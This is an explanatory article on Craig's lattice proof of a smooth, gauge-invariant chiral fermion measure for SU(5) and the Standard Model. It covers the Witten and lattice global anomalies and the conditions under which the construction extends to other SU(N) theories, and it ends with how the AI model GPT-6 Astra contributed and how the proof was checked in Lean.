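$$\exp\Big\{i\oint_\gamma(B_0+B_1+B_2)\Big\}=\frac{\mathcal T_0}{\mathcal T_1}\cdot\frac{\mathcal T_1}{\mathcal T_2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal T_2}{\mathcal T_3}=\frac{\mathcal T_0}{\mathcal T_3}.$$

The phases on the two intermediate lattices cancel. Suppose the fermion states return with phases of $100^\circ$, $40^\circ$, $10^\circ$ and $2^\circ$ on the four lattices. The comparisons then contribute $60^\circ$, $30^\circ$ and $8^\circ$, which add up to $98^\circ$. This differs from the original phase only by the $2^\circ$ left on the finest lattice.

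The curvatures cancel in the same way and leave $\Omega_0-\Omega_3$. Both results are exact after any finite number of refinements, and neither requires a weak gauge field.

Integrability requires the full sum to give $\mathcal T_0$ itself. For this, the sum of the $B_n$ must converge to a smooth, exponentially local current, and the phase on the finest lattice must tend to one for every closed loop, including loops that cannot shrink to a point. Small plaquettes alone do not guarantee convergence, because each refinement multiplies the number of sites in the trace by 81 while the bound on the plaquettes falls only by a factor of nine. The cancellation of anomalies among the fifteen fermion components compensates for the growing number of sites.

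## How the phase is fixed around every closed loop of gauge fields

Craig proves that the sum of the comparisons converges to a smooth, exponentially local current and that the curvature left on the finest lattice tends to zero. The current therefore has the right curvature, so at every admissible field the measure term and the chiral projector give the same phase around a tiny loop. It follows that $W$ and $\mathcal T$ agree around every loop that can shrink to a point. They can still differ around a loop that encloses a hole in the space of gauge fields, as they did in the two-state example with both poles removed. The Aharonov–Bohm effect is similar. Electrons that pass on either side of a solenoid move where the magnetic field is zero, but their relative phase depends on the flux inside the solenoid.

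### An anomaly that small loops do not reveal

Witten found in 1982 that this happens in SU(2) gauge theory with an odd number of left-handed doublets. Every representation of SU(2) satisfies $\operatorname{tr}R(X)^3=0$, so these theories have no local anomaly.

A doublet with both left- and right-handed components is equivalent to two left-handed doublets, and its determinant $\det D$ is real. A single left-handed doublet therefore contributes $\sqrt{\det D}$, whose sign must be chosen. One can choose the sign at one gauge field $A$ and follow the root smoothly to other fields. But in four dimensions, SU(2) has gauge transformations $g(x)$ that cannot be deformed continuously to the identity. Witten showed that along a path from $A$ to the transformed field $A^g$, an odd number of the eigenvalues whose product gives the root pass through zero. The root therefore changes sign, even though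 $A$ and $A^g$ are the same physical field. Taking its absolute value would restore gauge invariance, but the result would not depend smoothly on the gauge field.

Bär and Campos, in *Global Anomalies in Chiral Gauge Theories on the Lattice*, found the lattice form of this anomaly. On a lattice, every change of axes can be deformed into no change, because one can turn back the rotation at each site separately. The obstruction therefore appears as a closed loop of gauge fields with two halves:

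- Starting from links equal to the identity, one turns on the change of axes gradually: $U_t(x,\mu)=g(x)^t\,g(x+\hat\mu)^{-t}$. Every plaquette remains equal to the identity.
- One then shrinks the resulting links back to the identity: $U_t(x,\mu)=[g(x)\,g(x+\hat\mu)^{-1}]^{1-t}$. For general nonabelian fields this kind of shrinking can leave the admissible fields, but here it does not if the lattice is fine enough for $g$ to vary slowly from site to site.

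For one doublet, the fermion states return from this loop with $\mathcal T=-1$. Any smooth, local current with the right behavior under gauge transformations vanishes for smooth fields as the lattice spacing goes to zero. It therefore gives a $W$ close to one and cannot satisfy $W=\mathcal T$. Two doublets avoid this problem because the phases of different species multiply and $(-1)^2=1$. Bär and Campos also worked out the larger multiplets of SU(2). Only multiplets with 2, 6, 10 and so on components have the anomaly.

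Continuum arguments give no reason to expect such an obstruction for the 10 plus 5-bar. But some loops in the space of admissible lattice fields may have no continuum counterpart. Lüscher thought one would need control over all the loops in this space that cannot be shrunk to a point. Craig avoids having to classify them by calculating the phase around an arbitrary loop.

### Spacetime times the loop

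After $n$ refinements, the comparisons account for the phase $\mathcal T_0/\mathcal T_n$. Their sum converges to the measure term, so $W=\mathcal T_0$ if the phase $\mathcal T_n$ on the finest lattice tends to one. In the earlier example with four lattices, $2^\circ$ remained. The proof must show that this remainder tends to zero for every loop. Vanishing curvature on fine lattices does not guarantee this, because the curvature also vanishes for a single SU(2) doublet, yet $\mathcal T_n$ tends to $-1$ around some loops.

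Let $U_t$ be a closed loop of admissible fields, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. For each $t$, the reconstruction provides a five-dimensional color space at every point $y$ of spacetime. There is thus one color space for every pair $(y,t)$, and these pairs form the five-dimensional space

$$Y=T^4\times S^1.$$

$T^4$ is periodic spacetime, and $S^1$ is the circle formed by joining $t=1$ to $t=0$. The circle is not an extra dimension of the physical theory. The reconstructed connection $\nabla^0$ carries color vectors through spacetime, and the same rule of projecting onto the next color space carries them along $t$.

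Craig compares $\nabla^0$ with a second connection on the same color spaces, chosen so that a symmetry determines its loop phase exactly.

### Choosing two color vectors everywhere

To build the second connection, Craig first needs a smooth field of color vectors on $Y$ that is nonzero at every point. Some other kinds of vector field must be zero somewhere, such as a smooth field of tangent vectors on a sphere. A tangent vector has two components, and both can be zero at isolated points on a two-dimensional surface.

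A color vector in SU(5) has five complex components, or ten real ones. It vanishes only where all ten are zero, but $Y$ has only five dimensions. A generic smooth field of color vectors on $Y$ therefore has no zeros, and one can rescale it to length one.

The second vector must be perpendicular to the first, which leaves four complex components, or eight real ones. Eight is more than five, so a second vector also exists everywhere. One could choose a third, with six real components, and Craig does so when he treats other theories. A fourth would have only four real components, which is fewer than five, so its zeros could be unavoidable.

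The auxiliary connection $\nabla^1$ carries the two chosen vectors through $Y$ unchanged. It can only rotate the three remaining colors among themselves, so its transport matrices belong to an SU(3) inside SU(5). This SU(3) need not be the SU(3) of the strong force. It can also be a different subgroup of SU(5) for each loop, because the connection serves only to calculate a phase and never enters the measure.

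### The fifteen states under the auxiliary SU(3)

Colors 1, 2 and 3 rotate, and colors 4 and 5 are fixed. The states of the 10 are antisymmetric pairs of different colors. A pair of rotating colors transforms like the conjugate of the third rotating color, so the pairs 12, 13 and 23 form an antitriplet. A pair with one rotating and one fixed color transforms like the rotating color.

| States | Number | Under SU(3) |
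|---|---|---|
| 10: pairs 12, 13, 23 | 3 | antitriplet |
| 10: pairs 14, 24, 34 | 3 | triplet |
| 10: pairs 15, 25, 35 | 3 | triplet |
| 10: pair 45 | 1 | singlet |
| 5-bar: conjugates of 1, 2, 3 | 3 | antitriplet |
| 5-bar: conjugates of 4, 5 | 2 | two singlets |
| Total | 15 | two triplets, two antitriplets, three singlets |

This is the particle content of QCD with two quark flavors, plus three particles without color. A right-handed quark counts as a left-handed antiquark, so each quark flavor supplies one triplet and one antitriplet. The theory is no longer chiral for the auxiliary connection, and the phases should cancel as they do in QCD.

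### Why the auxiliary phase is exactly one

Complex conjugation turns a triplet into an antitriplet, so one can define a map $J_{\rm col}$ on the fifteen states that conjugates all components and exchanges each triplet with an antitriplet. Applying it twice changes nothing, so $J_{\rm col}^2=1$. The map is antiunitary, meaning that it preserves lengths and replaces every complex coefficient by its conjugate.

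The spin components have a conjugation of their own, $J_{\rm spin}$, which commutes with all the gamma matrices. Its square is $-1$. The combined map $J$ therefore has

$$J^2=-1,$$

and for the auxiliary connection it commutes with the Hermitian Wilson operator. It turns allowed fermion states into allowed fermion states.

Carry the allowed states once around the loop, and let $Q$ be the unitary matrix with which they return. This transport has to include the rotation of the color axes by the auxiliary connection, because otherwise it need not respect $J$. With the rotation included, $Q$ commutes with $J$. If $v$ is an eigenvector with $Qv=\lambda v$, then

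$$Q(Jv)=J(Qv)=J(\lambda v)=\bar\lambda\,Jv,$$

so $Jv$ is an eigenvector with the conjugate eigenvalue. It is also perpendicular to $v$. An antiunitary map satisfies $(Ja,Jb)=(b,a)$, and with $a=v$ and $b=Jv$ this gives

$$(Jv,v)=(Jv,J^2v)=-(Jv,v),$$

which is possible only if $(Jv,v)=0$. The eigenvectors therefore come in pairs, and each pair contributes $\lambda\bar\lambda=1$ to the determinant. The same argument applies to the antifermion states, so the auxiliary phase is exactly $+1$.

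The minus sign in $J^2=-1$ is essential. Ordinary complex conjugation has square $+1$ and commutes with the real matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is $-1$. Only the sign in $J^2=-1$ guarantees that an eigenvalue of $-1$ has a partner. For a single SU(2) doublet, the color conjugation also has square $-1$. The two minus signs cancel, $J^2$ becomes $+1$, and an unpaired $-1$ can occur, in agreement with Witten's anomaly.

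### Returning to the reconstructed connection

The phase $\mathcal T_n$ belongs to the reconstructed connection $\nabla^0$, and its transport does not include the extra color rotation. Two corrections are therefore necessary. To find the first, Craig joins the connections by a straight line,

$$\nabla^r=\nabla^0+r\,(\nabla^1-\nabla^0),\qquad0\le r\le1,$$

and puts each intermediate connection on the fine lattice. With $r$ along its length and $t$ around it, this is a cylinder of gauge fields, so the loop again does not have to shrink.

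The field strength along this line can be much larger than admissibility allows on the original lattice. But it is bounded, so the plaquettes on a lattice of spacing $h$ differ from the identity by at most a constant times $h^2$. The halved SU(2) potential from the earlier example gave a plaquette 0.77 from the identity. If its field strength is spread evenly over the square, two refinements reduce this distance to about 0.01. The number of refinements a cylinder needs depends on the loop. This construction could not define a measure with uniform bounds for all gauge fields, but here it only has to establish the phase of one fixed loop.

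Let $P$ be the projector onto the allowed states at each point of the cylinder. The difference between the loop phases at its two ends comes from the curvature

$$\kappa=i\operatorname{Tr}\{P\,[\partial_rP,\partial_tP]\}.$$

The second correction removes the color rotation from the transport at $r=1$. If $A_t$ is the matrix that generates this rotation as $t$ advances, the correction is

$$m=i\operatorname{Tr}\{(P-P_+)\,A_t\}.$$

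This is the anomaly summed over all sites, with $A_t$ in place of the gauge parameter $\omega$. Since the auxiliary phase is one, the phase on the fine lattice is

$$\mathcal T_n=\exp\Big\{-i\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\kappa\,dr\,dt-i\int_0^1m\,dt\Big\}.$$

Because the anomalies of the fifteen components cancel, a contribution to either trace can be nonzero only if it contains at least five color matrices. The curvature $\kappa$ contains two, from the changes in $r$ and $t$, so at least three more must come from the gauge field on the fine lattice. Each of these three contributes a factor of $h^2$. One power of $h$ is the length of a fine link, and the other arises because one can choose color axes for which the potential is zero at the site and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The correction $m$ contains only one color matrix, so it needs at least four more. The number of sites grows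 as $h^{-4}$.

| Correction | Color matrices at the start | Further ones needed | Bound per site | Bound after summing over sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of connection, $\kappa$ | 2 | 3 | $h^6$ | $h^2$ |
| Removal of color rotation, $m$ | 1 | 4 | $h^8$ | $h^4$ |

Each refinement divides the first bound by 9 and the second by 81, so both corrections vanish and $\mathcal T_n$ tends to one.

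The count assumes that the fermion paths in the trace stay within a small patch around the site. On a fine lattice, paths that leave the patch, including those that go all the way around the periodic lattice, need on the order of $1/h$ steps or more, and the gap of the Wilson operator makes their contribution fall exponentially with the number of steps. These bounds hold for the full traces, without assuming a weak gauge field.

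It follows that $W=\mathcal T$ for every closed loop of admissible fields. There is no sign ambiguity, because the proof determines the phase itself, not its square or logarithm. Lüscher's abelian proof determined one kind of loop phase only up to a sign, so it needed an extra condition on the odd charges.

### Building the measure

The measure now follows from Lüscher's recipe. Transport a measure $s_0$ from a reference field $U_0$ to any field $U$ in the same connected part of the space, and correct it by the inverse of the current's phase for the path:

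$$s(U)=W[\text{path}]^{-1}\times(\text{transported }s_0).$$

Two paths to $U$ form a closed loop $\gamma$, and their results differ by the factor $\mathcal T[\gamma]\,W[\gamma]^{-1}=1$, so the choice of path does not matter.

In the two-state example at $\theta=60^\circ$, the measure term is $-\frac14$ per radian of $\beta$. We start with the state $v$ at $\beta=0$ and go to the opposite side of the circle.

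| Path | Transported state | $W^{-1}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ from 0 to $\pi$ | $e^{-i\pi/4}\,v$ | $e^{i\pi/4}$ | $v$ |
| $\beta$ from 0 to $-\pi$ | $e^{i\pi/4}\,v$ | $e^{-i\pi/4}$ | $v$ |

On the lattice there are many basis vectors, and the individual vectors may still depend on the path, but only the phase of their product matters for the measure. Lüscher therefore multiplies only the first transported basis vector by $W^{-1}$. For any basis $v_k(U)$ chosen at $U$, the phase factor $e^{i\varphi_v(U)}$ is the determinant of the matrix that relates the chosen and transported bases, times $W^{-1}$ and the initial phase. Nearby fields have nearby paths, so the measure is smooth even where no smooth choice of basis exists for all fields at once.

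The measure is also gauge-invariant. Turning on any change of axes gradually, site by site, gives a path from $U$ to its transformed version. Craig proves that the current satisfies the divergence equation, which ensures that the corrected transport along this path only rotates the measure along with the axes.

Some changes of axes leave every link as it was, and these could still have multiplied the measure by a phase. For example, multiply all five colors at every site by $e^{2\pi i/5}$. This rotates each state of the 10 by $e^{4\pi i/5}$ and each state of the 5-bar by $e^{-2\pi i/5}$. In a gauge field with instanton number one, the numbers of allowed fermion and antifermion states differ by three for the 10 and by one for the 5-bar. The total phase is

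$$e^{3\cdot4\pi i/5}\,e^{-2\pi i/5}=e^{2\pi i}=1.$$

In general, gradually turning on such a change of axes takes the gauge field around a closed loop, and $W=\mathcal T$ guarantees that the measure returns unchanged.

### The theorem and the phases it leaves free

In Theorem 4.1, Craig states that for overlap fermions in the 10 plus 5-bar of SU(5), there is a positive plaquette bound $\varepsilon$, independent of the lattice size, for which some current meets all of Lüscher's conditions: smoothness, exponential locality, gauge covariance, the divergence equation, full integrability and the behavior of an axial vector. This current determines a smooth, gauge-invariant fermion measure for all admissible fields on a finite periodic lattice, up to a constant phase for each connected component of the space of these fields.

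The theorem applies to fields for which $D$ has zero modes and to fields with different numbers of fermion and antifermion states. Neither the current nor the transport requires an inverse of $D$.

The constant phases are free because no path of admissible fields connects one component to another. For example, fields with different instanton numbers lie in different components. Only the relative phases of the components can affect expectation values.

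Physical requirements restrict them. One is cluster decomposition, which demands that experiments far apart do not influence each other. Consider a field with two instantons at a great distance from one another. Its weight should be the product of the weights for the separate instantons, so if one instanton has the phase $e^{i\theta}$, two must have $e^{2i\theta}$. A field with instanton number $Q$ then has the phase

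$$e^{i\theta Q}.$$

The parameter $\theta$ is the theta angle of continuum gauge theory. It has no effect in perturbation theory, but different values can define different theories. Witten finds the same freedom in his continuum version, where choosing the phases for a set of reference fields with nonzero instanton number fixes the theta angles.

The symmetry of the current does not determine these phases. For instance, a reflection of the lattice changes $Q$ into $-Q$, so a choice of phases can break a discrete symmetry that the current respects. Craig leaves the remaining phases to be fixed by physical considerations in further work.

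## From SU(5) to the Standard Model and other theories

Theorem 4.1 is about SU(5), where each link has 24 free parameters. A Standard Model link has twelve: eight for SU(3), three for SU(2) and one for U(1). In the grand unified theory that Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed in 1974, the other twelve belong to additional gauge bosons, which turn quarks into leptons and make protons decay. Nobody has observed these particles, and Craig's lattice Standard Model does not contain them, because its path integral runs only over Standard Model links. SU(5) is used only to find the phase of the fermion measure. One converts each Standard Model link into an SU(5) matrix and takes the phase that the theorem assigns to the resulting field, much as a function on a plane gives a function on any line in that plane.

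### The map into SU(5)

A Standard Model link consists of a matrix $g_3$ in SU(3), a matrix $g_2$ in SU(2) and a phase $z$ for hypercharge. The map is

$$\phi(g_3,g_2,z)=\begin{pmatrix}z^{-2}g_3&0\\0&z^3g_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has determinant $(z^{-2})^3(z^3)^2=1$, as SU(5) requires. The first three SU(5) colors are the colors of the strong force, and their hypercharge, multiplied by six as before, is $-2$. The other two form a weak doublet with hypercharge 3. These values determine the charges of all fifteen fermion components, because hypercharges add for the pairs of colors in the 10 and change sign in the 5-bar.

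| SU(5) states | Under SU(3) | Under SU(2) | Hypercharge × 6 | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10: two of colors 1–3 | antitriplet | singlet | −2 − 2 = −4 | Up antiquark |
| 10: one of colors 1–3, one of 4–5 | triplet | doublet | −2 + 3 = 1 | Quark doublet |
| 10: colors 4 and 5 | singlet | singlet | 3 + 3 = 6 | Positron |
| 5-bar: conjugates of 1–3 | antitriplet | singlet | 2 | Down antiquark |
| 5-bar: conjugates of 4–5 | singlet | doublet | −3 | Lepton doublet |

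This is exactly one generation. A Standard Model link acts on these fermions as its SU(5) image does, so the overlap operator and the chiral projectors are the same matrices in both descriptions, apart from a fixed change of basis. The SU(5) measure at the field $\phi(U)$ is therefore a measure for the Standard Model field $U$.

The measure also keeps the properties the theorem guarantees. It stays local because $\phi$ acts on each link separately. It is gauge-invariant because a change of axes in the Standard Model is also a change of axes in SU(5). A closed loop of Standard Model fields becomes a closed loop of SU(5) fields, which the theorem covers, so $W=\mathcal T$ needs no further proof.

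The measure term follows from the chain rule. If $\eta_3$ and $\eta_2$ are small changes in the SU(3) and SU(2) parts of a link and $\theta$ is a small change in the angle of $z$, then

$$\mathfrak L^{\rm SM}_\eta[U]=\mathfrak L_{\phi_*\eta}[\phi(U)],\qquad \phi_*\eta=\begin{pmatrix}\eta_3-2i\theta&0\\0&\eta_2+3i\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Witten uses the same embedding to show that the Standard Model has no global anomaly. Its gauge group is not simply connected, so his classification of global anomalies does not apply to it directly. But its fermions also form a representation of SU(5), which is simply connected, and that representation is free of anomalies. Before Craig's paper, Wang and Wen's *A Non-Perturbative Definition of the Standard Models* (2018) had already gone from SU(5) to the Standard Model, starting from a different lattice proposal for SU(5).

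### Three generations, neutrinos and the Higgs field

The muon and the tau have the same gauge charges as the electron, and the heavier quarks repeat the charges of the up and down quarks. Three generations therefore have three copies of the same projector, and their measure is the cube of the measure for one generation. The measure terms add and the loop phases multiply, so if $W=\mathcal T$ for one generation, then $W^3=\mathcal T^3$ for three. The same argument applies to any number of generations.

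The fifteen components do not include a right-handed neutrino. Its antiparticle would be a gauge singlet, a left-handed fermion with no color, weak charge or hypercharge. Craig writes that "gauge singlets contribute no gauge-field-dependent measure term". The links act on a singlet as the identity, so its allowed states are the same for every gauge field. One can therefore add right-handed neutrinos without changing the construction.

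Craig's construction contains only links and fermions, without the Higgs field or the Yukawa couplings that give quarks and leptons their masses. Hsu (2026) notes in *The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* that "Craig does not reconstruct scalar fields". Hsu's own version adds the Higgs field and has no right-handed neutrino.

A scalar field has no handedness, so putting the Higgs field on a lattice does not raise the difficulties that chiral fermions do. Adding it would not reopen the problem of the fermion measure, because the chiral projectors depend only on the links. A Yukawa coupling would be an additional term in the action. The electron's, for example, joins the lepton doublet, the positron and the conjugate of the Higgs field, whose hypercharges add to $-3+6-3=0$. A complete lattice Standard Model needs these terms, but the theorem does not cover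 how the theory behaves with them.

### Four possible gauge groups

The map $\phi$ sends some different Standard Model elements to the same SU(5) matrix. Take

$$c_6=\left(e^{2\pi i/3},\,-1,\,e^{i\pi/3}\right),$$

where the first two entries multiply the identity matrices of SU(3) and SU(2). Then $\phi(c_6)=1$, because $e^{-2\pi i/3}e^{2\pi i/3}=1$ and $e^{i\pi}(-1)=1$. So $c_6$ has no effect on any fermion in the table. A quark doublet, for example, acquires the phase $e^{2\pi i/3}\cdot(-1)\cdot e^{i\pi/3}=1$. It has no effect on the Higgs field or the gauge bosons either.

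The six powers of $c_6$ form a group $\mathbb Z_6$. One can treat all six as different elements of the gauge group, or identify some or all of them with the identity. This gives four possible groups,

$$G_q=\frac{SU(3)\times SU(2)\times U(1)}{\mathbb Z_q},\qquad q=1,2,3,6.$$

Perturbation theory cannot distinguish the four groups. It expands around links equal to the identity, where all four have the same twelve generators, and $c_6$ is far from the identity. As Hsu points out, the known particles are compatible with all four groups.

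The groups allow different additional particles and different magnetic fluxes. A particle is compatible with $G_q$ only if the elements of $\mathbb Z_q$ leave it unchanged. For $q=6$, any colorless particle must have an electric charge that is a whole-number multiple of the positron's. If someone discovered a colorless particle with 1/6 of the positron's charge, only $q=1$ would remain possible.

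By contrast, hypercharge flux on a periodic lattice can be a sixth of the usual unit when $q=6$, if the SU(3) and SU(2) fields have a matching twist. A field with this flux does not come from any field of the product group. Craig's measure still covers it if the lattice has admissible fields of this kind, because $\phi$ takes the same value on all elements that $G_q$ identifies.

| $q$ | Smallest electric charge without color | Smallest hypercharge flux | Elements of $G_q$ with $\phi=1$ | Extra entry |
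|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | $2\pi$ | 6 | $z$ |
| 2 | 1/3 | $\pi$ | 3 | $z^2$ |
| 3 | 1/2 | $2\pi/3$ | 2 | $z^3$ |
| 6 | 1 | $\pi/3$ | 1 | $z^6$ |

The last two columns concern admissibility. For $q=1$, a plaquette equal to $c_6$ becomes the identity in SU(5), so it would pass the SU(5) bound even though it is far from the identity in the Standard Model group. To exclude such plaquettes, Craig adds a sixth diagonal entry to the matrix,

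$$\iota_q(g_3,g_2,z)=\begin{pmatrix}\phi(g_3,g_2,z)&0\\0&z^q\end{pmatrix},$$

and requires $\lVert1-\iota_q(U(p))\rVert<\varepsilon$ for every plaquette. For $q=1$ and the plaquette $c_6$, the extra entry is $e^{i\pi/3}$, which lies at distance 1 from the identity and violates the bound. The entry serves only to test the plaquettes and does not add a fermion.

$\varepsilon$ can stay the same as in the SU(5) theorem, because the norm of a matrix made of two diagonal blocks is the larger of the blocks' norms. Any plaquette that meets the new bound therefore also meets the old one in SU(5).

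### Two conditions for other SU(N) theories

Craig's proof also works for SU($N$) with other left-handed fermions if their representation $R$ satisfies two conditions. The plaquette bound may then depend on $N$ and $R$, but not on the size of the lattice.

The cubic condition is the usual gauge anomaly cancellation condition, $\operatorname{tr}R(X)^3=0$. It makes the sum over refinements converge, as it does for the 10 plus 5-bar.

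The argument about closed loops requires the pairing condition. Let SU(2) rotate two of the $N$ colors and leave the others fixed. The fermions then split into multiplets of isospin $j$, each with $2j+1$ states. Singlets have $j=0$, doublets $j=\frac12$ and triplets $j=1$. The condition is that each half-integer isospin occurs an even number of times.

For a general theory, Craig chooses $N-2$ color vectors at every point of spacetime and of the loop, so the auxiliary connection rotates only the remaining two colors. To fix the loop phase, he again needs a color conjugation with square $+1$. Integer isospins have one. For half-integer isospins, the conjugation $C$ has square $-1$, but two identical copies $v$ and $w$ together allow

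$$J_{\rm col}(v,w)=(Cw,\,-Cv).$$

Applying this map twice gives $(-C^2v,\,-C^2w)=(v,w)$, so its square is $+1$. If the number of copies were odd, one would be left unpaired.

The 10 plus 5-bar passes the test. Under the SU(2) that rotates colors 1 and 2, the 10 contains three doublets (13 and 23, 14 and 24, 15 and 25) and four singlets (12, 34, 35 and 45). The 5-bar contains one doublet and three singlets, so the total is four doublets and seven singlets.

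### Which theories pass

For $N\ge3$, one can check the cubic condition with a single generator, because SU($N$) has only one independent cubic invariant. One such generator gives colors 1 and 2 charge 1, color 3 charge $-2$ and the rest charge 0. The fundamental representation has one state for each color, so the cubes of its charges sum to $1+1-8=-6$. An antifundamental is its conjugate, so it contributes $+6$.

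Craig lists two infinite families. One has an antisymmetric two-index tensor, like the 10 of SU(5), and $N-4$ antifundamentals. The cubes for the tensor are

$$8-2+2(N-3)-8(N-3)=-6(N-4).$$

The 8 comes from the pair 12, and the $-2$ from the pairs 13 and 23. The other terms come from pairs with one of the $N-3$ uncharged colors. The other family has a symmetric two-index tensor and $N+4$ antifundamentals. The symmetric tensor also contains the pairs 11, 22 and 33, whose cubed charges add $8+8-64=-48$, for a total of $-6(N+4)$.

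For the pairing condition, each tensor contains $N-2$ doublets, one for each color that SU(2) leaves fixed, and otherwise only integer isospins.

| Fermions | Group | Sum of cubes | Doublets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisymmetric tensor, $N-4$ antifundamentals | $N\ge5$ | $-6(N-4)+6(N-4)=0$ | $(N-2)+(N-4)=2(N-3)$ |
| Symmetric tensor, $N+4$ antifundamentals | $N\ge3$ | $-6(N+4)+6(N+4)=0$ | $(N-2)+(N+4)=2(N+1)$ |

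Both families satisfy both conditions for every allowed $N$. The $N=5$ member of the antisymmetric family is the 10 plus 5-bar, and the symmetric family starts at SU(3), with a six-component tensor and seven antitriplets. More generally, for any combination of fundamentals, two-index tensors and their conjugates, the number of doublets is even whenever the anomaly cancels, so the cubic condition guarantees the pairing condition.

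Some larger tensors also qualify, such as the antisymmetric three-index tensor of SU(7) with two antifundamentals. Two identical copies of any set of fermions that satisfies the cubic condition qualify too, because doubling makes every multiplicity even. For SU(2), the theorem covers only real representations, for which Suzuki had already found a measure.

The construction of the Standard Model also works for other gauge groups. If a smooth map takes a compact group $H$ into SU($N$) and respects multiplication, one can evaluate the SU($N$) measure on the images of the $H$ links. For example, any five whole numbers that add up to zero define a map from U(1) into SU(5). The numbers 1, 1, 1, 1 and $-4$ turn the 10 plus 5-bar into a U(1) theory with six fermions of charge 2, four of charge $-3$, four of charge $-1$ and one of charge 4. The cubes of the charges, summed over all the fermions, give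 $48-108-4+64=0$.

The method works only for theories whose fermions already satisfy both conditions in the larger group. The sixteen-dimensional representation of Spin(10), which Kikukawa studied, maps that group into SU(16). But the fundamental representation of SU(16) has a cubic anomaly, so this map does not give a measure for Kikukawa's theory.

Craig writes of the pairing condition, "We do not claim that it is necessary", and there are good reasons to think it is not. A single SU(2) multiplet of isospin $\frac32$ fails the condition, but it has four components, and Bär and Campos found the global anomaly only for multiplets with 2, 6, 10 and so on. Craig's own example is SU(3) with the ten-component symmetric tensor and 27 antitriplets. The cubic anomaly cancels, but the theory fails the condition because isospin $\frac32$ occurs only once, in the states 111, 112, 122 and 222. The fermions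 have $15+27=42$ zero modes in the field of one instanton. This number is even, so by Witten's criterion for simply connected groups the theory has no anomaly. The version of the construction with continuum fermions covers this theory and every other anomaly-free representation.

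## What Craig did, what GPT-6 Astra did, and how the proof was checked

Craig is the paper's only author. He lists affiliations with the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics and the physics department, both at UC Santa Barbara, and with OpenAI. He writes in the acknowledgments that GPT-6 Astra "was essential to this result".

GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose OpenAI model that can complete tasks with very little human intervention, according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). In a test that Tabarrok describes in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026), it correctly answered 98% of 50 unpublished research-level problems in theoretical physics, for an average of less than three dollars each.

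Craig leads the particle theory group at Santa Barbara and is a permanent member of the Kavli Institute. He had already used OpenAI's models for a different kind of problem. OpenAI's *How Researchers Are Using AI to Chase a New Physics* (2026) describes FERMIACC, a system that Craig built with four other physicists, among them Amalia Madden and Inigo Valenzuela Lombera. When a particle collider produces an unexpected signal, its AI agents propose new particles or interactions that might explain the signal. Standard physics software then simulates the collisions, and the system compares the results with the data. A full pass can take less than ten minutes, while the same work used to take graduate students weeks.

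### The division of labor

Craig has described his work with Astra in the acknowledgments and in his post of 15 November. According to Newsroom America's report on the post, he had a strategy for the phase problem but had not been able to prove that it worked in every case it needed to cover. Craig says Astra "helped turn that strategy into a construction". The approach then went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts.

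| Part of the work | Credit, according to Craig |
|---|---|
| Extending Lüscher's abelian method by refinement | Craig |
| Carrying gauge fields to finer lattices | Astra |
| Showing that the comparisons converge | Astra |
| Detailed proof | Astra in the lead |
| Text of the paper | Craig, partly by rewriting a proof that Astra composed |
| Choice of tests, including the Lean proof | Craig and colleagues |
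| Carrying out the tests | Astra |
| Supplements on some of the tests | Astra |

Craig does not say which sections he wrote himself and which he rewrote from Astra's text. He also does not credit anyone with particular ideas in the proof, such as interpolating between operators instead of gauge fields, or comparing the reconstructed connection with an auxiliary one. Astra led the part of the work that includes these ideas, but that does not show who had them first.

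Little else about the process is public. The acknowledgments don't include the prompts or say how long the project took, how many attempts failed or how much it cost to run the model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the total cost of finding ten earlier solutions with an internal version of Astra at roughly $2,000. Even a complete transcript of Craig's project might not show how Astra found the proof because, as Semafor notes, the model appears to put less of its reasoning into words.

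### Astra's contributions to the construction

According to Newsroom America, Craig credits Astra with suggesting the right way to carry a given set of force fields onto finer grids. In the paper, this is the step from the original links $U$ to the fine links $F_hU$. Any refinement strategy needs such a step, but simple choices, such as dividing every link into three equal rotations, can fail. In U(1), a link with an angle of $179^\circ$ would become three links of about $60^\circ$ each. If the angle grows to $181^\circ$, which is the same rotation as $-179^\circ$, the three fine links would jump to about $-60^\circ$ each. The fine links would then not depend smoothly on the original ones, and a measure built from them might not either.

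The paper's construction avoids this problem by computing the fine links from the reconstructed connection, so it doesn't require taking the cube root of a link.

Astra also showed that the comparisons between successive lattices converge. Each refinement multiplies the number of sites by 81, so the contribution per site to $B_n$ must shrink by more than a factor of 81. Whether it does depends on the fermions' charges.

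Replacing the fermion representation $R$ with its conjugate $R^*$ reverses all charges. Conjugating the spin components shows that this replacement also changes the sign of every $B_n$. Each contribution to $B_n$ contains a trace over a product of color matrices. If this trace is the same for $R$ and $R^*$, the contribution equals its own negative and must be zero. Craig uses the fact that the two traces agree for products of up to four matrices whenever the cubic anomaly cancels.

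Hypercharge alone shows why the agreement ends there. Even powers of the charges are the same for $R$ and $R^*$, so only odd powers can differ. The sums for the fifteen components of one generation, with hypercharges multiplied by six, are as follows.

| Power of the charge | Sum over the fifteen components |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6-12+6-6+6=0$ |
| 3 | $6-192+24-54+216=0$ |
| 5 | $6-3072+96-486+7776=4320$ |

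The first contribution that can survive thus contains five color matrices. One comes from the change in the original links, and the other four come from the gauge field. As in the argument about closed loops, each matrix from the gauge field contributes a factor of $h^2$, where $h$ is the spacing of the fine lattice, so the bound per site is proportional to $h^8$. There are about $h^{-4}$ fine sites for each original one, so the bound on $B_n$ is proportional to $h^4$ and falls by a factor of 81 with each refinement.

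If the cubes did not cancel, three color matrices would be enough. The bound per site would be $h^4$, which the growing number of sites would exactly offset, so the terms of the sum would not have to shrink.

The measure term contains at least four color matrices from the gauge field, so it starts at the fourth power of the potential, as in Lüscher's perturbative solution.

Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, much of which is in the technical appendices. These begin on page 61 and are almost as long as the main text.

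### The formal proof in Lean

Craig introduces his checks with Carl Sagan's maxim that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The first check is a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, whether a person or a model wrote it.

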